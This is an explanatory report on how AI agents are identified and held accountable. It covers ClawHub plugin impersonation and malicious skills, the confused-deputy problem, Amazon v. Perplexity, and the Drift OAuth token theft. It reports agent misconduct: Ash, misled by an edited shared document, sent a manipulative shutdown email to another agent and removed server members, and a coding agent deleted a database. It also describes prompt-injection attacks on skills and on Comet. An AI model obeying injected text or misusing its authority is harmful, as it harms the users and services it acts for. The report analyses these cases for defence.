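Impersonation of publishers became an issue on ClawHub in June. The site also distributes plugins, packages of code whose names can begin with an organisation's name, as in "@microsoft". *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes 23 plugins that unrelated accounts had published under official-looking names. None contained malicious code, but they showed that users could not rely on a plugin's name to identify its publisher. HEAL Security reports that the security company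 Manifold notified ClawHub on 17 June and that the site had removed all 23 from its listings by 19 June. ClawHub also added a procedure for disputing names.

The rules were much stricter by late November 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub keeps each release out of search and installation until it passes automated security checks. The organisation's name at the start of a plugin's name must match an account the publisher controls. Publishers cannot label a skill with topics such as "verified", "official" or "trusted".

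Plugin publishers can also avoid storing a long-lived ClawHub token by using trusted publishing, in which ClawHub accepts a release after checking that it came from a particular automated process in a particular GitHub repository. If a publisher stops keeping a token, a thief cannot steal one from a configuration file. Some releases still need a token, including the first release of any plugin.

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for abusive publishers. An account that reaches the threshold can be warned automatically, then banned if the problem continues. Banned accounts can't use their tokens. In a dispute over an organisation's name, OpenClaw accepts evidence such as control of a web domain or a project's history on GitHub. But an ordinary publisher who uses a name of their own doesn't have to provide such evidence, and the publishing guide doesn't require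 a legal identity.

ClawHub's results on the five questions are therefore mixed when the questions are applied to publishers instead of agents. It issues tokens to user accounts, so an agent that publishes for its owner looks like the owner. It can establish that an account controls a name, but usually not which person or company controls the account. Everyone can see the account name. A stolen token works until somebody revokes it, and trusted publishing reduces the need to store tokens. ClawHub can hide one skill without banning its publisher. A banned publisher may be able to return under a new account.

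The scans check what a skill contains, not who published it, and scanners often disagree about which skills are malicious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub by three scanners. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged as malicious, more than 80 per cent were flagged by only one, and 0.69 per cent were flagged by all three. Some of these flags were probably false alarms, but a publisher who can evade one scanner has a good chance of getting a malicious skill into a marketplace that uses only that scanner.

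A correct scan can also go out of date. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes a June demonstration in which a security company placed a harmless-looking skill in popular marketplaces. Its text told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, and the company replaced the page at that address after the skill had passed every check. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that criminals have also used delay, copying existing skills and adding code to steal credentials later. One family of these copies reached 1.7 million downloads, but attackers can inflate download counts, so the number of victims may be far lower.

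### The confused deputy

Even if ClawHub had verified every publisher and every agent could recognise its owner, hostile instructions could still reach agents. An old problem in computer security shows why.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory to record usage statistics. A user told the compiler to save some output to the billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to change this file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Checking the compiler's identity would not have helped, because nobody had impersonated it.

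Agents are especially easy to confuse in this way because their instructions and reading material are both text. Shapira and colleagues showed this with a shared document. A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added invented holidays with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. When the researcher reminded it to check the date, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email intended to make it shut down.

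The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed several people from the server, including Shapira. Discord accepted the request because it came from the real Ash, which had permission to remove members. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to reach a second agent.

Malicious skills exploit the same arrangement. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, explains that a skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. An email provider would see an ordinary request from the right account. Injected posts on Moltbook work in much the same way, except that the agent reads them while browsing and does not have to install anything.

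Signing messages would not fully solve this. If Chris sends Ash a signed request to summarise a supplier's email, the signature proves that Chris made the request. But if the email contains instructions, Ash may follow them even though they did not come from Chris. Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these agents that an authentication layer would not remove.

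### What verification can and cannot stop

Verification works best against strangers who give direct orders. A small program outside the AI model could compare the sender's user ID with the owner's before allowing the agent to delete files or change its administrator. The false Chris would have failed this check in both channels, however convincing the messages were, because the program does not interpret them.

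Verified identities also let an agent treat its sources differently. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish information that may influence a decision from the authority to approve one. Suppose an agent has to send a report to a colleague. A document can supply facts for the report and a trusted staff directory can supply the colleague's address, but neither can give the agent permission to send the report to anyone else. To apply this rule, the system needs to know where each piece of text came from, which verification can help establish.

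The third benefit comes after an attack. If ClawHub knew which person or company was behind each account, it could remove everything that party had published and refuse its next application. This would have helped against the twelve accounts in February. It would do less against a criminal who pays other people to register, and the first victims would still lose their passwords.

None of this protects an agent when an attacker takes over a trusted account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker published altered copies of popular skills for coding agents. AIR Security found the malicious files in 487 public repositories on 26 November. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the files to twenty of these, which belonged to real developers, so anyone who checked the owner's name would have found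 a genuine developer. The marketplace skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills with three security audits marked as passed.

The same thing happened to Axios, a widely used software package unrelated to the news site. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reports that an attacker stole the Axios maintainer's publishing credentials and released a malicious version, which affected some computers running OpenClaw.

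An honest publisher can also pass on hostile text unknowingly. In the demonstration Hoppe describes, the skill's file never changed, so a signature on it would have stayed valid after the company replaced the linked page. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. The same is true of a skill and its publisher.

Preventing a confused deputy from doing harm therefore requires limiting its actions as well as checking identity. One approach is to give the agent only the authority it needs for the task. Zhou and Zhang also describe SkillGuard, a system that compares what a skill tries to do with the permissions listed in its manifest and those granted for the session. A weather skill permitted only to contact a forecasting service could not have read the agent's keys the way rankaj did, even if its publisher had been verified.

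Another system in their survey, ToolFence, checks where sensitive values in a request came from. It could let an agent send a report to an address from the staff directory but block an address that appeared in a stranger's email. The email might still fool the agent, but the agent could not send the report to that address. These controls depend on correct records of where information came from and can stop only the actions they can observe.

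## Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent shopping under its user's login

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon inside a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 to stop it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court decided that when the Assistant shops, the customer, not Perplexity, is probably the one accessing Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no US appeals court had previously applied the federal anti-hacking law to an AI agent. The ruling favours the company whose agent uses its user's login, but it leaves most of a shop's questions about an order unanswered.

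### Inside the customer's session

Comet runs on the customer's computer and uses Chromium, the open-source engine behind Google Chrome. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) describes the Assistant as Perplexity presented it to the appeals court. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The customer logs in to Amazon in the usual way, switches on the Assistant and types a request.
2. The browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
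3. The Assistant sends an encrypted screenshot, or a copy of the page's code, to Perplexity's servers, where the AI model runs.
4. The servers reply with an instruction, such as to click a button, and the browser carries it out.
5. The Assistant repeats this until the basket is ready, and the customer authorises the purchase.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly in this process, as Amazon's expert conceded. Every request comes from the customer's computer and carries the customer's cookies. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, says that an agent sharing all of a browser's cookies and passwords is basically the user. The model can use the access a password gives without seeing the password itself.

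Amazon objects mainly to Comet's user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Comet sends the same string as Chrome, which Amazon calls a disguise. Perplexity replies that Edge, Brave and Opera send much the same string. Educated Guesswork explains that websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy old ones, and even Chrome's string contains traces of Firefox and Safari. Copying Chrome is therefore normal for a browser, but it means Amazon cannot see when the Assistant takes over from the customer. Amazon alleges in its complaint that other browsers with agents do mark this change.

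PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's engineers learned to detect the Assistant by studying network traffic and browser data for a "fingerprint" that distinguished Comet from ordinary customer activity. Amazon began blocking the Assistant from customer accounts on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block.

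Amazon therefore cannot answer the five questions well. It can tell the agent from the customer only through detection work that one software update can undo. The agent has no identifier of its own, so neither Amazon nor anyone else can look up a verified owner, and the account leads only to the customer. Perplexity says that login details stay on the customer's device, which protects them from a breach at Perplexity, but a thief who copied a session cookie from that device could still use it. If Amazon suspends the account to stop the agent, it also shuts out the customer. Perplexity could presumably switch off the Assistant for one person, since the Assistant needs its servers, but Amazon cannot.

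### Why Amazon wants agents to announce themselves

The dispute began before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity was offering Buy with Pro, a feature that placed Amazon orders for subscribers through a few accounts that Perplexity ran itself. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) says that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms. Amazon says Perplexity broke that promise with Comet.

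Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. In a public statement, Amazon compares Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Buy with Pro better than it fits Comet. A travel agency usually deals with an airline through its own business account, whereas a Comet user is already Amazon's customer and is using their own Amazon account.

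The security argument is stronger. Comet is vulnerable to prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail. A similar attack could make Comet buy goods for a thief or write fake reviews. If the Assistant identified itself, it could still obey hostile text, but Amazon could tell its actions from the customer's and ask for extra confirmation when it adds a new delivery address.

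According to Educated Guesswork, this risk probably doesn't explain the lawsuit, since criminals have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers. The string Amazon asked for would also be easy to fake, unlike a cryptographically signed request.

Amazon's broadest claim is that it may restrict agents even when the customer has invited them. According to Kaba's letter, the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, and it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery that is already on its way. In its complaint, Amazon adds that it has to filter out adverts shown to agents because its advertisers pay only for human viewers.

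### Why Perplexity objects

Perplexity argues that the Assistant should be treated as the customer. When someone visits Amazon with Safari, the visitor is that person, not Apple, and Perplexity says the same is true of Comet. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Perplexity also says the account holders authorised the Assistant to use their own information, even if it did count as a separate visitor.

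Perplexity argues that it has no legal duty to send any particular user-agent string, and that Amazon wants a distinctive one so that it can block the Assistant and make customers look at adverts. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that Amazon itself told the court that the string would allow it to block the Assistant. The advertising motive is also plausible, since Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 and an agent can ignore sponsored products.

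Amazon also runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites. Perplexity says in its brief that Buy for Me has listed retailers' products without their knowledge or permission, including Perplexity's own merchandise. This makes Amazon's appeal to openness less convincing, but it has no bearing on Comet's safety.

Others worry about how far Amazon's argument might reach. Educated Guesswork points out that a website could use the same reasoning to forbid ad blockers and then sue the makers of browsers that include one. In a brief that supported neither secrecy nor shopping agents as such, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that journalists and researchers depend on tools that users choose to let into their accounts.

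The underlying dispute is over what Amazon may do once it can recognise an agent. If agents must identify themselves and platforms may refuse them for any reason, Amazon can veto its customers' choice of software. Perplexity would have much less reason to hide the Assistant if platforms had to admit agents that met reasonable security conditions. But Amazon would still lose advertising revenue, so a good technical standard would not settle the dispute by itself.

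### The injunction that never took effect

Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute against hacking, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep the Assistant out while the case continued.

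Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction on 9 March 2026. In her order, as quoted in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept entering Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. On that reading, a customer's permission does not authorize an agent to enter an account once the platform has refused it access.

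At the hearing, Chesney said that people ought to be able to use shopping assistants, but described herself as "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. She refused to make Amazon post the $1 billion bond that Perplexity wanted as security against its losses.

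The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it was due to take effect on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. On 30 March the court extended the pause until it had decided the appeal.

### Who "accesses" Amazon

The judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

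Amazon's lawyer proposed testing who was doing the shopping by asking what would happen if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer halfway through an order. The shopping would stop, so the customer could not be the only one doing it. Educated Guesswork, whose author listened to the hearing, counters that Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons and could instead ship a smaller one that ran on the customer's computer. The Assistant would then pass Amazon's test, but Amazon would probably dislike it just as much.

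On 4 August the court sided with Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning depended on the meaning of the word "access", which the Supreme Court had interpreted in 2021 as entering a computer system or a part of one.

The judges first considered Perplexity's own servers. They took their technical description largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, they found it consistent with both companies' accounts. The browser talks to Amazon, the Assistant reads what the browser displays, and Perplexity's servers talk only to the Assistant, so Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers directly.

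The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court held means a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". The customer, rather than Perplexity, gains access by using that tool. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves mean that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

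The argument depends most on this last step, which is also its weakest. A company also counts as a person under the statute, and the Assistant follows instructions from both the customer and Perplexity, so calling it a tool does not establish whose tool it is. Educated Guesswork notes that a browser maker could send commands unrelated to the customer's request, and the traffic would still come from the customer's computer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to examine what each provider does. A provider that does enough would become the legally relevant actor, but the court did not define how much is enough.

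The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve real ambiguity in such laws against liability. If Perplexity's access was unauthorized, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it, and the court doubted that Congress intended this.

*Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) explains that *Power Ventures* did not bind the judges because the earlier court had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. Perplexity preferred a precedent about a browser extension that passively collected data, but the judges thought the Assistant did more than that. The California claim failed along with the federal one because California's law, though it defines access more broadly, still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

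The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. The judges considered the evidence of security risk limited and thought customers who had a worse shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. They added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided only what Amazon was likely to prove, on the evidence collected so far. It said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents.

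| Question | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Does Perplexity access Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops? | Probably not, under either statute. The customer does |
| Can a customer authorise an agent that Amazon has refused? | The court stopped at "access" and did not reach authorisation |
| Can Amazon restrict agents in its contract with customers? | Amazon keeps its power to regulate access through its terms of service. The court did not decide whether any customer had broken them |
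| Could Perplexity be liable on other grounds, such as trespass or interference with a contract? | Open |
| Can Amazon block the Assistant by technical means? | The court did not order Amazon to admit it, and did not decide whether Perplexity may evade a block |
| Must an agent announce itself? | No ruling either way |

Contract law is an awkward alternative for Amazon. According to Perplexity's brief, Amazon has acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers but not Perplexity. Amazon could enforce the conditions by suspending customers who use Comet, but it would be turning away people who want to buy from it. It has more leverage over the businesses that sell in its store, and since 4 March 2026 its agreement with them has required agents to identify themselves as automated.

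The ruling also depends on how Comet is built. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their customers use. An agent whose browser runs in the provider's data centre would not fit the court's description, even if it bought the same item for the same customer. This is an odd legal distinction, because the shop has the same need to know who is responsible in both cases.

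On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the lawsuit continued in the district court. By 21 September, Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling rests on a description of how Comet communicates, so the accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns that description. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, so it was still using technical barriers after losing the injunction.

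### One wrong order

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant for one pack of batteries and it orders twelve. Or suppose a dishonest seller hides an instruction in a product photo that makes the Assistant buy an expensive headset and send it to the seller's accomplice. Perplexity says a purchase needs the customer's authorisation. If so, either the customer approved the basket without reading it properly, or the attack got around that step.

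Because the agent uses the customer's login, Amazon's records show a regular customer buying batteries from their usual computer. Amazon can hold the customer to the order, or accept a return and bear the cost. It has little legal recourse against Perplexity, since the two have no contract under the Conditions of Use, the computer-fraud claim will probably fail, and the other claims are untested. In the headset case, Amazon could also act against the seller, but it has no particular reason to search the photo for hidden instructions if it doesn't know an agent was shopping.

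The customer can return the batteries like any other buyer. Recovering money from Perplexity would be harder because the customer would have to show that the Assistant had misunderstood the request. The best evidence is the screenshots on Perplexity's servers, which Perplexity deletes within 30 days. Perplexity's terms may not help either. According to Kaba's letter, they disclaim responsibility for data security, which would matter for the headset, even if not for the batteries.

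Perplexity can answer that the customer gave the instruction and approved the purchase. If the customer did ask for twelve packs and now regrets it, the screenshots could show that the Assistant was not at fault. Perplexity might also want to pursue the dishonest seller, but Amazon has the seller's details.

Suppose the Assistant has its own verified identity, and the order arrives with a record that the Assistant may buy one pack for this customer and spend up to $20. Amazon could reject the order for twelve before charging anyone. It could also reject the headset, however convincing the hidden instruction was, as long as Amazon's ordinary software enforced the limit. If similar orders kept coming from the same agent and the same listing, Amazon could remove the listing and pause the agent while its customers kept shopping by hand.

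The customer could also use the record, rather than Perplexity's screenshots, to prove that the agent had exceeded its authority. Perplexity could use it to prove that a disputed order came from the customer and not from the Assistant.

Each Assistant would still need a registered owner. If that were the customer, as Perplexity's argument about the user's shoes implies, Amazon would learn that software had placed the order but would have the same person to pursue as before. If it were Perplexity, Amazon could ask the company to accept terms covering mistaken orders. The August ruling doesn't settle which of them it should be, because it was about access to a computer rather than responsibility for a purchase.

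Identifying Perplexity without the customer would not be enough. Buy with Pro orders came from accounts that Perplexity managed, so Amazon could trace them to the company. But customers risked trouble returning goods because the purchases were not in their own accounts.

A separate identity for the Assistant would give the customer much better evidence when an order went wrong, but Amazon could also easily use that identity to refuse the Assistant before it ordered anything.

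## Agents inside companies: stolen tokens and directory entries with a named owner

Amazon never agreed to let Perplexity's Assistant into its store, whereas a company chooses which agents to connect to its own records. But someone else may then obtain an agent's access. In August 2025, an attacker stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, and used them to copy customer records from many organisations.

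### The theft from Drift

A company uses Drift to talk to visitors on its website and can connect it to Salesforce, an online service that stores details of customers, sales and support requests. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce then issues tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another without a password. Salesloft kept its customers' tokens in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account, so a single break-in to that account could expose many companies' records.

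Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and searched it for secrets. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either account, or why the company stored the tokens in the cloud. One possible link between the two accounts is that the attacker also copied secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, where developers often put passwords.

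Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine. They were bearer tokens, so Salesforce checked what they allowed but not whether Drift was presenting them. Multi-factor authentication didn't help because it protects a person's login, and an administrator had already approved Drift. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes the same weakness in a related fraud, in which criminals persuaded staff to approve a malicious app. Because Salesforce issues the tokens itself, the app's activity can look like a trusted partner's.

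Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker exported data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. It concludes that the attacker mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins. The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

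Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking how much data Salesforce would release. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

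Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token on 20 August, which ended the attacker's access to Salesforce. Cloudflare learned only three days later that the theft had affected it. Google discovered on 28 August that the attacker had also taken email tokens, and revoked them. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesloft could revoke OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves.

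Drift did well on most of the five questions. Salesforce could distinguish it from human users, its connection was traceable to a known company, and customers' administrators could see which company that was. Salesforce could also cut Drift off while a customer's staff kept working. But Drift failed on the fourth question because a thief could use a copied token to act as Drift, so having its own identity gave it little protection.

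### A directory entry for each agent

Companies normally keep a directory of employee accounts, which their other systems check to decide who may log in. Programs often get a service account instead. Kalyanasundaram objects that service accounts have no designated owner or expiry date, so they can remain active after everyone has forgotten what they were for. Kalyanasundaram proposes registering each agent in the directory, with a named person responsible for it.

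Microsoft offers this through Entra Agent ID, an addition to its Entra directory service. Agent ID was moving from public preview to general availability in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026).

Suppose the design firm that ordered the chairs uses Entra, and its office manager sets up the purchasing agent. The agent gets its own identity, based on a blueprint, a template of permissions and policies for one class of agents. The firm could create the chair-buying agent and the toner agent from the same blueprint and still tell them apart. Microsoft says its own platforms can register new agents automatically, and compares the identity to the number a factory stamps on a car.

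Every new agent identity must have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for its purpose and for deciding whether the firm still needs it. If the office manager creates the agent and names nobody else, she normally becomes its sponsor. An automated service that creates an agent must name a sponsor.

The firm is still the owner in the sense that it answers to outsiders for the agent, and the sponsor answers for the agent inside the firm. Microsoft, however, uses "owner" to mean a technical administrator, a role labeled "technical owner" in the table. A manager is a third, optional role for agents that also have a user account, which they need for some services designed for people.

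| | Sponsor | Technical owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every agent need one? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can fill the role? | A person or certain kinds of group | A person or another program | A person |
| Can they change the agent's credentials and settings? | No | Yes | No |
| Can they switch the agent off? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can they switch it back on? | No | Yes | No |

Microsoft has clarified the last row since it first described these roles. Some of its documentation said sponsors could re-enable an agent, but Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to that documentation, reports that they can only disable it. If a sponsor disables the wrong agent, a technical owner or an administrator has to re-enable it. This limits the damage a sponsor can do, but it may also make cautious sponsors slow to disable an agent.

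#### Permissions, credentials and logs

The sponsor can request an access package (a bundle of permissions) for the agent and must give a business reason. *Control 2.26*, a guide to governing agents in Entra, recommends an expiry date for every package except those for the lowest-risk agents, and renewal only with a person's approval. The purchasing agent might get access to supplier contracts for six months and lose it automatically if nobody renews the request.

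To use a company system, the agent requests a token in its own name. Guardz's *The Anatomy of Entra Agent ID* explains that this token carries the permissions the firm has granted to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to borrow the office manager's login. An agent can also act on behalf of a particular user, with that user's authority, but this requires a different kind of token.

The firm also has to choose how the agent proves its identity when it requests a token. Kalyanasundaram accepts a shared secret for low-risk agents in controlled settings, but recommends certificates or signed requests where more is at stake. With these, the firm can stop storing a reusable password with the agent. He would also require a person's approval for the riskiest actions.

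According to Microsoft, Entra keeps an audit log of administrative changes and a sign-in log of authentication events. The firm could use these logs to see who gave the purchasing agent access to the contracts and when the agent signed in. To find out which contracts the agent read, the firm would also need records from the system that stores the contracts. Kalyanasundaram wants each agent's own records to include the agent, its user, the resource and the time.

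#### When the sponsor leaves

When an employee leaves, an agent they sponsor can keep running with nobody responsible for it. By default, Entra transfers the sponsorship to their manager. *Control 2.26* suggests adding a workflow that warns the manager and any other sponsors beforehand, and passes the case to the firm's head of AI governance if the transfer does not work properly.

An agent can also remain enabled after it is no longer needed. Microsoft recommends that companies set rules for how long an agent may be inactive before the system deactivates it. A sponsor can delete an agent provisionally, and a technical owner can later restore it or delete it permanently. In an emergency, an administrator can disable an agent's blueprint, which stops every agent based on it.

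Deleting an agent's main identity may not be enough if it has created other agents. Kalyanasundaram argues that retiring an agent should also remove the identities and permissions of any agents that depended on it. Otherwise the firm could close the purchasing agent's account but leave its price-checking helper with access to the contracts.

Entra does well on the five questions inside the firm. Its systems can distinguish an agent from its user, and each agent's sponsor is an employee the firm already knows. Administrators can see the sponsor's name and disable one agent without locking anyone out. A thief may still be able to use the agent's credential, depending on how the firm sets it up. An outside marketplace gains little from this unless it can check the firm's records.

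### Checking the process and locking away the token

A directory can confirm that an agent exists, but not that a particular program is that agent. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities, checks this by inspecting the program itself, so the program doesn't need a stored password.

In a typical installation it works as follows:

1. An administrator records what a genuine copy of the agent looks like, for example which container (a packaged program) it runs in and on which machines.
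2. The agent starts without a secret and asks a small helper program on the same machine for a credential.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request and compares its properties with the administrator's record.
4. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived credential, which the system renews while the agent is running.

A SPIFFE credential can be a certificate with a private key, which supports proof of possession, or a signed token, which usually works as a bearer token. A thief who copied the agent's code from GitHub would get neither, because SPIFFE creates the credential only when the agent runs.

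Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE and the closely related WIMSE work to be the most mature way to authenticate agents. Like other identity checks, this approach doesn't detect prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction is still running in the right container.

SPIFFE also can't help much when an agent has to use a service that only accepts OAuth tokens. In that case the company can use a token vault, a separate service that stores long-lived credentials and issues temporary ones. Auth0 describes how its own product does this. When a user first approves the connection, the vault stores a long-lived refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens. The agent asks for an access token for each operation, and the vault's operator checks the request against its policy. The agent receives a token that lasts minutes, uses it for one call and discards it.

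An attacker who takes over the agent's memory gets only the current short-lived token, and the agent has fewer credentials to misuse. At PocketOS, a vault might have kept the coding agent from reaching the token it used to delete the database, but the policy would still have had to block any request by the agent for a token that allowed the deletion.

A vault is an attractive target because it holds many agents' long-lived tokens in one place. An attacker who breaks into it can take those tokens, so giving the agents short-lived tokens offers no protection.

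### How many companies do this

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures suggesting that 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. They say the rest use credentials inherited from people. That would be about a third of organisations if the groups don't overlap, but many probably use more than one method. Otsuka and colleagues don't give the sample size or name the sponsor, so the figures are a rough indication that separate identities are still uncommon and don't support comparisons between industries or countries.

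They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which found that companies had 144 of them for every human identity. This count covers service accounts, keys and other programs as well as agents, so it suggests how much a company would have to sort through to identify its agents' credentials. Kalyanasundaram cites the same ratio from an industry report that found most of these identities had more access than they needed.

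### Replaying the Drift theft

A named sponsor would not have stopped the attacker from logging in, because Salesforce would have accepted the token whoever the directory listed as sponsor. At most, the sponsor could have removed the connection beforehand if the company no longer needed it, and served as a contact for investigators. Limits on where the token worked or what it could access would have helped more.

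The best evidence comes from Okta, a Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce records and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's account is believable despite its commercial interest, because the restriction was an ordinary Salesforce setting. Drift had published the addresses it used, so other customers could have set the same restriction.

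Few did, perhaps because of the work involved. CyberScoop describes the process as manual, often laborious and dependent on every supplier's help. The restriction would also be weaker against an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's systems, because the requests would come from an approved address. The attacker had been inside Drift's AWS environment but made the Salesforce requests from elsewhere.

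Proof of possession would have stopped the attacker from using the tokens on their own computers if Salesforce had required it and Drift had stored the private keys separately from the tokens. The safest place for the keys would have been hardware that never releases them.

SPIFFE might have interrupted the break-in earlier. If Drift's programs had obtained credentials through SPIFFE, the attacker would have had fewer passwords to find in the code and environment variables. Salesloft hasn't said exactly how the attacker reached the tokens, so it is impossible to tell whether this would have been enough. An attacker with sufficient control of the AWS account could also have started a program that met SPIFFE's requirements.

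Short-lived access tokens alone would have done little to stop the attacker, who also had refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens until somebody revokes them. Even without refresh tokens, a ten-minute access token would have been enough for the final export from Cloudflare, which took just over three minutes.

A vault would have helped only if the attacker couldn't reach it. Salesloft already stored its customers' tokens in one place, and moving them to a vault in the same AWS account might have changed little. If each customer had kept its own refresh token and issued Drift a temporary token for each task, the attacker would have had to keep making requests through Drift. The customer could then have refused unusual requests, such as one to export every support case.

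Narrow permissions would have reduced the loss even if every other control had failed. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and an agent with that job presumably doesn't need to export years of support correspondence. A company could allow the agent only to create new cases and read the one it is handling. The attacker could still have copied some data, but finding 104 API tokens would have been much harder.

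Cloudflare's staff later used its logs to reconstruct the theft, even though the attacker had deleted the export job. The logs did not prevent the theft or reveal it in time. An automatic limit on large exports would have had a better chance of stopping it than an alert, because a person might not have seen the alert within three minutes.

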